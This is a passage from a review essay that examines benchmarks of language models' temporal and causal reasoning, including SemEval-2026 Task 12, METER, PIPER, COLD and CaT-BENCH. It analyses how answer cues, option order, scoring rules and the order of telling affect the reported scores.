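Scores fell by 5 to 7 points on four activities, which is consistent with models sometimes mistaking closeness in time for causation. Four of the five models improved on the fifth activity, planting a tree. Its 10,000 questions come from only 260 sets of events, the fewest of any activity, so a few easy sets could have a large effect. The drops are also hard to interpret because a step just before the premise may be one of its real causes. Joshi and colleagues describe the nearby events as causally implausible but do not explain how they excluded real causes.

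The answer key also depends on a narrow definition of cause. Joshi and colleagues say it would be a mistake to call boarding a plane a cause of waiting at the luggage belt, although nobody could wait there without having flown. Under MAVEN-ERE's definitions, boarding would be a precondition, which counts as causal. A model that uses this broader definition could find two right answers to some questions. Five graduate students answered 100 of the questions and averaged 92%, ranging from 99% on questions about cakes to 83% on questions about buses.

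### Direct causes of real events

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems identify the direct cause of a real event, given a collection of news articles. It has 2,831 questions on 60 topics from 2016 to 2025. Each topic comes with about 20 articles, including some irrelevant ones that the organisers added on purpose.

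Language models extracted the events and put them on a timeline. Three models then rated how likely each earlier event was to have caused a later one. Three people labelled the candidate pairs as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one, and a majority vote set the final label. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

The organisers used three kinds of distractor:

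- Later events, such as consequences of the event in question.
- Events that share names or keywords with it but did not cause it.
- Background conditions and indirect causes.

In one question, videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, a former Japanese prime minister, circulate on social media. The right answer is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options are that the gun was handmade, that security guards arrested the suspect, and that Abe became deputy chief cabinet secretary in the early 2000s. The last one is easy to reject because it happened long before the assassination.

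The distractors in the background group may be easier for language models than they look, because the organisers chose events that the three rating models had scored as weak causes, and other models may well score them similarly. Cao and colleagues do not report scores by kind of distractor, so it is unclear which kind caused the most errors.

### Scoring more than one right answer

About 44% of the training and development questions have more than one right option. (Teams use development questions to tune their systems before the final test.) An answer earns 1 point if it lists exactly the right options, half a point if it lists only some of them, and nothing if it includes a wrong one.

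This rule rewards caution. Suppose a system is certain that option A is right, gives option B a probability *q* of also being right, and has ruled out the others. The average scores are:

- A alone: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × ½ = 1 − *q*/2
- A and B: *q*

Adding B raises the expected score only if *q* is greater than two thirds. A system that follows this rule will often leave out causes to which it assigns a better than even chance of being correct.

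### How the winning system reached 95%

Nineteen systems appear on the final leaderboard, with scores from 0.30 to 0.95. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which filters out irrelevant articles, uses a language model to assess each option, and then corrects the model's answers with fixed rules.

| Score on the final test | Model alone | With the rules | Gain |
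|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with extended reasoning) | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.907 | 0.943 | 0.036 |

The rules halved the points Claude was losing, and applying them didn't require rereading any articles. Some of them rely on quirks in how the organisers built the questions. Nearly 23% of the questions list the same option twice, and a model that chooses only one copy of a right answer loses half a point, so one rule makes the system treat both copies alike. Other rules work across questions about the same event. For example, if the system answers "None of the others are correct causes" to one question, a rule rejects that question's other options wherever they reappear.

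These corrections are logically sound, but they depend on having many overlapping questions and would not help someone asking a single question about a single event. About 0.91 is therefore a better estimate of how well these models identified causes from the articles. But that score comes from a test in which only 18% of questions had several right answers. On the development questions, where 47.5% did, the same three models scored between 0.80 and 0.83.

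### Choosing too few causes

Karafyllis and colleagues compared the errors of 14 models on the 400 development questions. The models left out right options 1,389 times and chose too many 52 times. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right answer to 91% of questions with one right option, but to 53% of those with several.

For 42 of the questions, no model gave a fully correct answer. The team found three common patterns in these failures. In 18 questions, models named one link in a chain of causes and left out the rest. In 11, they chose the cause closest to the event. In nine, they chose the most dramatic cause, as when all 14 models attributed a prime minister's resignation to the Beirut explosion but left out the destruction of medical facilities.

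The team attributes these patterns to assumptions the models share from training, rather than to the prompt. But all the models received the same prompt, with instructions to avoid chains with several steps and to choose several options only if each would be enough to cause the event by itself. Following these instructions would produce the first two kinds of error. Testing the same models with instructions to choose every contributing cause would show how much the prompt matters.

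Some of the errors are also debatable. One question is why Taliban fighters spread across the streets of Kabul. Twelve of the 14 models answered that the Afghan president had fled the country, but the answer in the key is that US troops had begun withdrawing in early July. The correct answer is supposed to be the most direct cause, and the president's flight is arguably more direct.

*uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent the opposite error, choosing too many options. The system scored 0.80. Whether a model names too many causes or too few may therefore depend on how a team sets it up.

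### Answering from the options alone

A simple check for cues is to remove the question and keep only the options. Any score above chance means that the options hint at the answer, though not necessarily through their style. For example, a reader who sees only Ramona's two endings can infer that the story is about changing jobs and that such stories often end with a new job. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) cites an earlier finding that a person could pick the right ending 78% of the time without seeing the story.

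A model may make the same kind of inference. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, measured how much a BERT-based system gained from the story:

| Accuracy (%) | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Endings only | 80.6 | 69.1 |
| Story and endings | 90.1 | 82.0 |

Given only the endings from the original test, BERT scored 8 points higher than the simple style classifier. It may have detected subtler features of style or guessed what the stories were about. Inferring a missing question takes some knowledge of events, so a model that scores well without the question may still know something about them. But such a score does show that a model can do well on the test without working out the relation in the question.

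Two controls separate these possibilities. The first shows the model each option by itself. Any style cue, such as a negative word, remains, but the model can no longer compare the options to infer the question. If its score drops sharply, it was probably comparing the options.

The second control is to test on mirrored pairs like those in the balanced COPA. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it gets exactly one right, whether it chose by style or by guessing the question from the options. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, this model scores zero, while one that guesses separately on each question would score 25%. Scoring by pair is a better test of whether a model uses the question, although it does not rule out word associations between the question and the right option.

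The models tested without the question in this section were released in 2019 or earlier. Their scores are evidence of flaws in the tests, but not of how much current models rely on such cues.

### The order of the options

Some models favour a particular letter or position. In COLD, GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small model from 2021, scored between 50.00% and 50.01% on all five activities. Random guessing on 10,000 questions would typically score about half a percentage point above or below 50%, so the model almost certainly gave the same letter nearly every time.

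Placing the right answer equally often under each letter, as Task 12 approximately does, makes always choosing the same letter no better than guessing. But it does not show how often a model's answer depends on position. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option test and chooses A for the rest will score 62.5%. If a researcher asks each question four times, moving every option through all four positions, the model will still average 62.5%, but it will be right in all four positions only on the half it knows.

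Joshi and colleagues took a similar precaution in a second experiment, which tested models on whether one event makes another more or less likely. They posed each question twice, with "increase" first as option A and then as option B, and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives "increase" a probability of 0.6 when it is A and 0.3 when it is B. The average is 0.45, so the model slightly favours "decrease" overall, although it favoured "increase" in the first version.

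Teams can also address the effects of option order during training. One Task 12 team, CausalMinds, shuffled the options while fine-tuning the small model GPT-4.1-mini and scored 0.88, matching some much more complicated systems.

### Answers without options

When a model writes its own answer, there are no distractors to provide cues or let it reach the answer by elimination, and the order of the options no longer matters. But written answers are harder to grade. Asked what caused the mayor to fetch a megaphone, a model might write "the sound failed", "the storm" or "to be heard by the crowd". The first matches the correct answer in different words, the second is a true but indirect cause, and the third is a purpose rather than an event. Graders have to decide which to accept, and they may disagree, just as annotators do about causes.

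The options also show how direct the expected cause is. If they include the loudspeaker failure but not the storm, the model does not have to choose between the two. In a written-answer test, the question has to specify how direct the cause should be, or the scoring has to accept every cause that the passage supports. Otherwise, a model may score lower than on the multiple-choice version only because it gave a different cause in the causal chain.

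A compromise is to keep the options but have the model judge each one separately. Terao and Tachioka (2026) did this in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, using a second program to combine the judgements, and scored 0.91. Grading remains automatic, and the language model cannot choose an option merely because the others look worse, but an option's wording can still reveal whether it is correct.

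## Whether models use the passage, general knowledge or the order of telling

Even when the answer options contain no clues, a model can answer correctly from general knowledge or from the order in which the passage mentions the events. Researchers can distinguish between these by changing the passage and checking whether the answer changes with it.

### Three changes to a passage

One question about the harbour story is whether the loudspeakers failed before someone fetched the megaphone. People usually fetch a megaphone because the sound has failed, so general knowledge suggests that the failure came first.

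| Version | Passage | Right answer | From general knowledge | From order of telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The loudspeakers went dead. The mayor then fetched a megaphone. | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Passage removed | (none) | Not settled | Failure | – |
| Unusual events | The mayor fetched a megaphone. Its squeal then knocked out the loudspeakers. | Megaphone | Failure | Megaphone |
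| Told out of order | The mayor fetched a megaphone. The loudspeakers had gone dead. | Failure | Failure | Megaphone |

The original version can't show whether a model used the passage, general knowledge or the order of telling, because all three lead to the same answer. If a model still answers "failure" with the passage removed, general knowledge is enough to answer the original question, although the model may not have relied on it when it had the passage. A model that answers "failure" to the unusual version is following general knowledge against the text. Answering "megaphone" to the version told out of order suggests that the model followed the order of telling.

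Right answers are weaker evidence that a model understood the passage than they seem, because it can get the unusual version right by following the order of telling and the version told out of order right by using general knowledge. A passage with both changes prevents this: "The loudspeakers went dead. The mayor had fetched a megaphone, and its squeal had knocked them out." Here the megaphone came first, but both the order of telling and general knowledge suggest that the loudspeakers failed first.

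### When general knowledge is the right source

Using general knowledge is often correct, because writers leave out what readers can fill in. For example, a reader told only that the mayor fetched a megaphone and that the loudspeakers were not working will sensibly infer that the loudspeakers failed first.

Answer keys differ on whether to allow this. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) requires the label "too hard to tell" for pairs whose order rests only on their position in the narrative or on a plausible sequence. Under that rule, a model loses a point for the sensible inference about the megaphone. A model is clearly wrong only when the passage settles the order and the model answers differently.

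*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that small, seemingly irrelevant details also affect people's reasoning about everyday causes.

The wording of the question can also affect whether a model uses the passage or general knowledge. If a story says that an illness lengthened someone's life, a model asked whether illness lengthens life may still say no, because it usually doesn't. Adding "according to the story" makes it clear that the question is about the story.

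### Questions that need the passage

EV2's validators deleted questions that they could answer without the context, but a model may have learned facts that the validators didn't know. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used models for this check instead. It took cause-effect pairs from EventStoryLine, MAVEN-ERE and two other corpora, and presented each pair without its passage to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. It kept a pair only if all three models classified it as having no inherent causal link.

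The finished benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three five-option questions. One asks for a cause or effect in the passage, one asks what a new action would lead to, and one asks what would have happened if something in the past had been different.

| Accuracy (%) | Cause or effect | New action | Different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.2 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
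| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

GPT-5 had denied all of these links without the passage, but it found 93% of the causes and effects when given the passage. This is good evidence that the model uses the passage, but not proof, because the two tests differ in form. Some of the wrong options contradict the passage or go beyond it, and the model might be able to rule them out from their wording alone. Testing it with only the options would show how much the wording helps. The passages can also state a cause outright, with words such as "because", so the task may require finding a link more than inferring one.

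Models score lower on the other two questions, which also require them to infer something the passage does not say. Li and colleagues conclude that models become less faithful to the passage on these questions. The answer keys may also be more open to dispute, since Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the expected outcomes before people edited and checked them.

### PIPER: fourteen datasets with a passage

In *PIPER*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined 14 existing datasets into a benchmark of 18,366 questions. They dropped questions whose answer does not appear in the context, so that the scores would depend less on recalled facts. The benchmark includes written-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These cover temporal and causal relations, counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise), and a mixed group of subevents and conditions.

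Each score averages two measures, the share of answers that match the key exactly and the overlap in words between answer and key.

| Score (%) | Temporal | Causal | Counterfactual | Subevent and conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 73.3 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 73.8 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 71.8 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, step by step | 70.9 | 67.1 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
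| Llama2-70B, question only | 60.3 | 66.6 | 56.5 | 42.3 |
| Llama2-70B, step by step | 52.7 | 54.3 | 49.5 | 39.4 |

The causal column includes e-CARE, so part of that score measures how well models judge plausibility rather than how well they read a passage. The last column is a weak measure of how well models understand subevents, because it combines them with conditions.

Step-by-step prompting lowered most scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that an early error in the reasoning carries through to the answer, and that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge about events.

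The grading may be a better explanation for GPT-4o, whose causal average fell only because of one set of questions with written answers. Its score on that set dropped from 46.2% to 21.6%, while it gained between 1 and 3 points on the other three causal sets. A correct written answer loses marks if it uses different or additional words, and step-by-step prompting may have made such answers more common. Llama2-70B had a wider problem, as its score on e-CARE, which is multiple choice, fell from 75% to 51%, about the level of guessing.

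The team also had GPT-4o sort the errors that smaller models, such as those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, made when prompted to reason step by step. In nearly 30% of the errors, the model ignored the passage or looked at the wrong part of it. The rest had other causes, such as faulty reasoning about the events or failure to follow instructions. The analysis doesn't cover larger models.

### Training that subtracts the answer without the passage

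Lu and colleagues then tried to train models to rely more on the passage. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. The method runs each training question twice, with and without the passage, and combines the scores:

adjusted score = score with passage − α × score without passage.

The team set α to 0.5. Suppose that, given the unusual version of the harbour story, the model scores "failure" at 2.0 and "megaphone" at 1.8, so the wrong answer scores slightly higher. Without the passage, the scores are 2.0 and 0. The adjusted scores are 1.0 for "failure" and 1.8 for "megaphone". With only these two words to choose from, the probability of the right answer rises from 45% to 69%.

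Training adjusts the model to raise the right answer's adjusted score relative to the others. A one-point rise in the right answer's score adds a full point to its adjusted score if it occurs only when the passage is present, but half a point if it also occurs without the passage. The method therefore favours learning from the passage over learning typical answers.

A second part of the method aims to keep the model from relying on irrelevant parts of a passage. It uses GPT-4o to remove those parts, then trains the model to give similar outputs for the full and shortened versions.

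The training set had 10,000 questions, drawn from the training portions of ten datasets. These are the results for Qwen1.5-7B:

| Score (%) | Temporal | Causal | Counterfactual | Subevent and conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7 | 62.4 | 49.5 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 41.7 |
| Subtraction only | 69.8 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 48.6 |
| Shortened passages only | 69.0 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 48.3 |
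| Both | 70.3 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 48.4 |

The full method, with both parts, raised the model's temporal score 10.6 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from two datasets of yes-or-no judgements. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered "positive" to every question in both datasets, and scored 50% on one of them, TRACIE. The full method raised this to 76%. On the other three temporal datasets, it added only about 2 points.

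The team correctly interprets the repeated "positive" as a sign that the model wasn't using the passage, but the cause may have been a general failure of training rather than overreliance on general knowledge. Training with shortened passages also fixed the problem without any subtraction, and adding subtraction to it raised the four averages by at most 1.3 points. The results therefore don't show that subtraction made the model use the passage. Comparing the trained models' scores with and without the passage would be a more direct test.

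### Typical order and order of telling in the news

Instead of changing passages, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, looked for existing ones that go against a usual pattern. They counted how often a pattern occurs with each temporal relation in a training set:

share = times the pattern occurs with this relation ÷ times it occurs with any relation.

In TORQUE, a set of questions about temporal order, killing comes before arresting in 69% of cases, so a passage in which the arrest comes first could conflict with this pattern. The team measured four kinds of pattern this way, based on the events themselves, the order in which the text mentions them, their verb tenses, and the grammatical link between them.

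The paper's opening example shows how hard it can be to find a clear conflict. The narrator goes to see the doctor, then adds, "However, I was more seriously sick". The intended answer is that the visit came before the sickness, but "more seriously" implies that the narrator was already ill.

The table compares two models on MATRES pairs that go against each pattern and pairs that do not. RoBERTa was trained on MATRES, while GPT-3.5 received only instructions. The scores are micro-F1, which pools all pairs and is similar to accuracy here.

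| Micro-F1 (%) | RoBERTa, conflict | RoBERTa, no conflict | GPT-3.5, conflict | GPT-3.5, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order of the events | 59.7 | 75.7 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| Order of telling | 59.2 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 85.8 |
| Tense | 54.8 | 72.8 | 36.7 | 60.3 |
| Grammatical link | 58.5 | 70.0 | 28.6 | 57.7 |

The usual order of the events made a difference of 16 points to RoBERTa's score but only 2 points to GPT-3.5's. RoBERTa was trained on the same corpus that supplied the counts. The order of telling had a far larger effect on GPT-3.5's score, which fell from 86% to almost zero.

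Fang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 used the position of the events as a shortcut, but it may simply have tended to answer "before". In the printed MATRES examples, the first event in the pair also comes first in the text, so both explanations predict the same answers. About half the pairs are "before", and a model that always gave that answer would have a macro-F1 of about 17% over all pairs, close to GPT-3.5's 20%. ChatGPT, a closely related model, did not show the same collapse on pairs told out of order, scoring 38% on them and 40% overall.

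The team tried to correct these habits by having the model answer first and then write short stories in which the two events had a different relation. The team then gave it these stories as examples. This raised GPT-3.5's score on event pairs told out of order from 2.6% to 16.6%. But examples that the model wrote without being told to use a different relation raised the score to 15.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on contradicting the first answer.

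Later evidence on flashbacks is mixed. Sakhawat and colleagues found lower accuracy on event pairs told in reverse order, but no significant effect after controlling for the true relation and the distance between sentences. In video, *NEST* (2026) reports that five of seven models scored zero on flashback relations. The other two had F1 scores of 13.04% and 28.57%. These match the fractions 3/23 and 2/7, so the test set may contain very few flashbacks.

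### Causes in stories told backwards

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated stories to specification, which gave them more control. A language model invented events, a program linked them into chains of 4 to 20 events, and the model wrote a sentence for each link. The model told some stories forward, from the first cause to the last effect, and others in reverse.

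The test question is whether one event directly or indirectly caused another. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reverse story begins with the fundraiser, then describes the wine tasting that made it possible, and then the exhibition that led to the tasting. The passage includes every link, so a reader can answer without general knowledge.

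GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones. Step-by-step prompting and worked examples made little difference. Its accuracy on reverse stories fell as the stories became longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models had the same difficulty with reverse order.

GPT-4o's accuracy was only slightly lower on stories with branching causes, in which one event has several effects or several events share an effect. The order of telling affected accuracy much more than the causal structure did.

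### Stories that go against general knowledge

The same team wrote stories with unusual causal links. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, lack of sleep to happiness, and happiness to better thinking. These stories stated each cause before its effect, so relying on the order of telling would give the right answer and could not explain a model's mistakes.

They also built chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. For each pair of events, they asked the model whether a causal effect would be unusual, and compared its accuracy on usual and unusual pairs. They had GPT-4o write some of the stories and made the others by joining sentences from the original web pages.

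| GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Question only | Step by step | Chain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written story, usual link | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written story, unusual link | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Joined web sentences, usual link | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Joined web sentences, unusual link | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Some errors on joined sentences may come from the answer key. In one printed chain, bankruptcy leads to bad credit, bad credit to rejection, and rejection to anger. The rejection in the first part is a lender refusing a loan, but the angry person is a "serial bully" with an abusive upbringing. Nothing in the passage suggests that bankruptcy caused this anger, although the key lists it as a cause.

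The model-written stories are more coherent, and GPT-4o still scored 33 points lower on their unusual links, which is stronger evidence that general knowledge overrode the text. The prompt asked for the answer "according to the hypothetical narrative", so answers based on what usually happens were not justified. However, the answer key treats causation as transitive (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C), which philosophers dispute, so some "no" answers about distant events in a chain could be defensible.

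### Putting the events in a chain first

For the last column of the table, the model instead received the story and a list of its events, and arranged the events in a causal chain. A program then read each answer from the chain, counting every earlier event as a cause of every later one. This almost removed the gap between usual and unusual links and made GPT-4o about as accurate on reverse stories as on forward ones.

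Yamin, Gupta and colleagues suggest that building the chain makes the model process the whole story. When they gave GPT-4o both its own chain and the story and asked the question again, the gain on reverse stories disappeared. The model could evidently extract the right order but did not use it when answering.

The procedure also makes the task easier. The prompt for the CauseNet stories specifies that all the events belong to a single chain, so the model only has to determine which event comes first, not whether an unusual link exists. Adding this information to the ordinary question would show how much of the gain comes from it.

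The human check has the same limit. Graduate student reviewers reconstructed the chains from the stories and the lists of events. For each kind of story, both reviewers recovered the exact chain in at least 97% of 150 cases. This shows that the order of the causes was clear, but the reviewers did not answer the yes-or-no questions that the models found difficult.

### Whether newer models still have these problems

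In the same experiments, GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning did as well on reverse stories as on forward ones. It also did much better than the other models when a story contradicted general knowledge. It made a few mistakes on forward stories, where several older models were almost perfect. The team takes this as a sign that the model was reasoning rather than relying on the order of telling.

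An earlier study by three of the same researchers gives a less favourable result. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a single premise and asked about a consequence that the premise did not state:

| Premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fits general knowledge: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
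| Adds something new: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts general knowledge: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% |

Guessing would score 50%. An irrelevant premise caused few problems, and GPT-5 was almost perfect with one.

In one study, the stories state every link, so the model only has to follow the text. In the other, the model has to use one unusual premise and rely on general knowledge for the rest. In the cactus example, it is unclear how much general knowledge should still apply. If deserts expand, cacti have more room, but heavy rain can still rot their roots. A "no" answer may mean that the model did not use the premise, or that it used a fact that the premise does not change. GPT-5's low score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than GPT-4o's errors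 on stories where the text determines the answer.

### Inferring a cause from a sequence

A model can also mistake sequence for causation while learning. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on statements about events with names such as "event3" and "event8". These names have no usual order, so general knowledge could not help.

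When every training sentence named the earlier event first, as in "event3 preceded event8", the 7-billion-parameter model chose "event3 causes event8" in 93% of cases. When the test reworded this as "event8 is caused by event3", the model chose that statement in only 2% of cases. Training on sentences such as "event8 followed event3" reversed the pattern, and the model chose the first wording in 0% of cases and the second in 100%.

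The model may have learned nothing about causes, because the test measured the probability it gave to the final event name in each sentence. After many sentences in which "event8" follows "event3", a model will give "event8" a high probability after "event3", whatever verb stands between them.

Mixing the order of mention in the training sentences greatly reduced this effect. The models then tended to conclude that an earlier event caused a later one, an error known as the *post hoc* fallacy. They made this error more often than the 33% expected from guessing among three options, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, made it more often than the smallest.

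The models had to choose whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Knowing only that X came first rules out Y causing X, but does not decide between the other two options. The test had no "cannot tell" option, so the models had to go beyond the evidence whichever of the two they chose. Adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others made the models choose "no causal relation" more often for pairs the statements did not cover.

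### Steps in recipes

The order in which a recipe gives its steps is not always necessary, because some steps could swap places without affecting the dish. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) has 2,840 questions, such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?", written from 57 recipes in which the dependencies between steps are marked. The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

| Macro-F1 | Answer only | Answer, then explanation |
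|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Random guessing would score 0.50. GPT-4o recognised 92% of the dependent pairs of steps but only 19% of the independent ones, so it answered "yes" to most questions. Lal and colleagues suggest that models take the order of the steps in the recipe as a sign that one depends on the other, but a general tendency to say "yes" would give the same result.

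Asking for an explanation after the answer raised GPT-4o's recall on independent pairs to 57%. The model writes the explanation after answering, so the request itself must have changed how it answered. Reasoning before the answer helped less, with a score of 0.60. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80 and still did slightly better on dependent pairs than on independent ones.

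The team also swapped independent steps in the recipe and repeated the question, to which the answer should still be "no". GPT-4o gave the same answer both times for only 48% of questions, compared with 84% for Llama3-8B, one of the weakest models. A model can be perfectly consistent on this test if it always answers "yes" or treats every later step as dependent on every earlier one.

Some changed answers may be right. In the printed example, the swapped recipe first beats cream until it thickens and later adds sugar and beats until stiff peaks form. The answer key lists these steps as independent because the sugar is supposedly for the dough. But dough does not form stiff peaks, so the second step is almost certainly the next stage of whipping the cream. A model that changes its answer to "yes" has probably understood the recipe correctly.

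*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) removes the order of telling by shuffling the steps of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of practical instructions, and asking models to restore the order. GPT-5.6-sol did best, with 63.0% of procedures exactly right, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 59%. For procedures with nine or more steps, the best score was 33.1%.

Here the model must order the steps using only the goal and general knowledge of such tasks, with no passage to follow. Exact matching also marks an answer wrong if it swaps two steps that could go in either order, which is more likely in long procedures. When GPT-5.6-sol wrote whole procedures, an automatic judge that allowed harmless differences in order found no critical failure in 92% of them. This was a different task, but the gap between that figure and the exact-match results suggests that some of the orders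 marked wrong would work.

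## Whether answers stay consistent when the question is turned round

A model's answer about two events limits which other answers it can consistently give about the same passage. Researchers can therefore keep the passage the same, ask about the events in several ways, and check whether the answers can all be true. If they can't, researchers know that at least one is wrong without needing an answer key.

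### Three kinds of check

Suppose a model reads the harbour story and answers "yes" to "Did the storm come before the festival?" These answers would be consistent with that one:

| Change | New question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the events | Did the festival come before the storm? | No |
| Reverse the relation | Did the storm come after the festival? | No |
| Do both | Did the festival come after the storm? | Yes |
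| Reword the question | Was the storm over when the festival opened? | Yes |

A model that says "yes" to everything passes the last two checks, so a test also needs questions for which the answer should change.

Asking about three events can expose contradictions that no single pair contains. Suppose a model gives these answers:

1. The storm came before the festival.
2. The speech took place during the festival.
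3. The speech came before the storm.

Any two of them could be true together. The conflict appears when each answer becomes an order of start and end points. The storm ends before the festival starts, the festival starts before the speech starts, and the speech ends before the storm starts. Put together, these give:

storm ends → festival starts → speech starts → speech ends → storm starts

Together, the three answers imply that the storm ended before it began, so at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In the harbour story, the third answer is wrong. In a story where the speech and then the storm both took place during the festival, the same three answers would still contradict each other, but the first would be wrong.

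Some sets of answers cannot contradict each other. If the storm came before the speech and the speech came after the song, any of Allen's 13 relations could hold between the storm and the song. Two of those relations can be combined in 169 ways, and Sakhawat and colleagues count only 97 that determine the third relation.

### Swapping "before" and "after"

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, took 224 yes-or-no questions about the order of two events and gave each one a partner by swapping "before" and "after". The right answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no". These are results for models of that time, which saw a few worked examples first:

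| Share of pairs (%) | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67 | 27 | 5 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 46 | 49 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 34 | 62 | 4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 12 | 85 | 3 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Two of the models repeated their answer more often than random guessing would, which suggests a general preference for "yes" or "no". A repeated answer is right for one question in the pair, so GPT-4 answered about 81% of the individual questions correctly (67% plus half of 27%).

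Qiu and colleagues count the same answer to both questions as inconsistent, but only two "yes" answers contradict each other. Two "no" answers are compatible if the events happened at the same time, although the correct relation for these pairs is always "before" or "after". The share of true contradictions for GPT-4 may therefore be lower than 27%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made every tested model less likely to give the same answer when the question was turned round. For three of the LLaMA models, however, the share of pairs with both answers right also fell. The share with both answers wrong must therefore have risen, so these models became more consistent but less accurate.

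### Having the model ask the opposite question

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to use such pairs to improve answers. The model first writes the opposite question, for example by changing "after" to "before", and answers it. It then answers the original question with the opposite question and its answer in view. These are the results on the questions from Qiu and colleagues:

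| | Accuracy, ordinary prompt (%) | Accuracy, opposite question (%) | Pairs with an error, ordinary prompt (%) | Pairs with an error, opposite question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4 | 75.9 | 57.6 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6 | 87.3 | 39.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 | 88.8 | 36.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 93.8 | 20.1 | 8.0 |

Kim and Hwang call the last two columns "inconsistency", but by their definition a group of related questions is inconsistent if any answer in it is wrong. A model that gets both questions in a pair wrong counts as inconsistent, even though its answers agree. The measure also falls whenever accuracy rises. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, 25% of pairs would contain at least one error at 86.4% accuracy, and 12% would at 93.8%. Inconsistency would then fall by 13 points, and it actually fell by 12. The method made GPT-4o more accurate, but these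 figures don't show that it improved consistency beyond what the extra accuracy would produce by itself.

For GPT-4o, much of the gain may also come from reviewing its first answer. When it did this without the opposite question, it scored 93.1%, three fewer correct answers out of 448 than with the opposite question. The opposite question helped Llama-3-70B more, since the best alternative reached only 81.0%.

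Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Token Matters* that models can still give inconsistent answers when "Is event A before B?" is changed to "Is event A after B?" They traced the answers to a small number of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step. The important heads attend either to words such as "before" or to the marks that separate parts of the text. Adjusting how strongly they attend improved performance. Some contradictions may therefore arise because "before" or "after" has too little influence on the answer, even when the model has read the story correctly.

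### Converse relations when the dates are known

*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) gives the start and end years of two historical events and asks whether a given one of Allen's relations holds between them, so models don't need to interpret a story. One question asks whether the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) came before the Second World War (1939 to 1945) without overlapping it. The answer is "true" for half of the questions, so guessing would score 50%.

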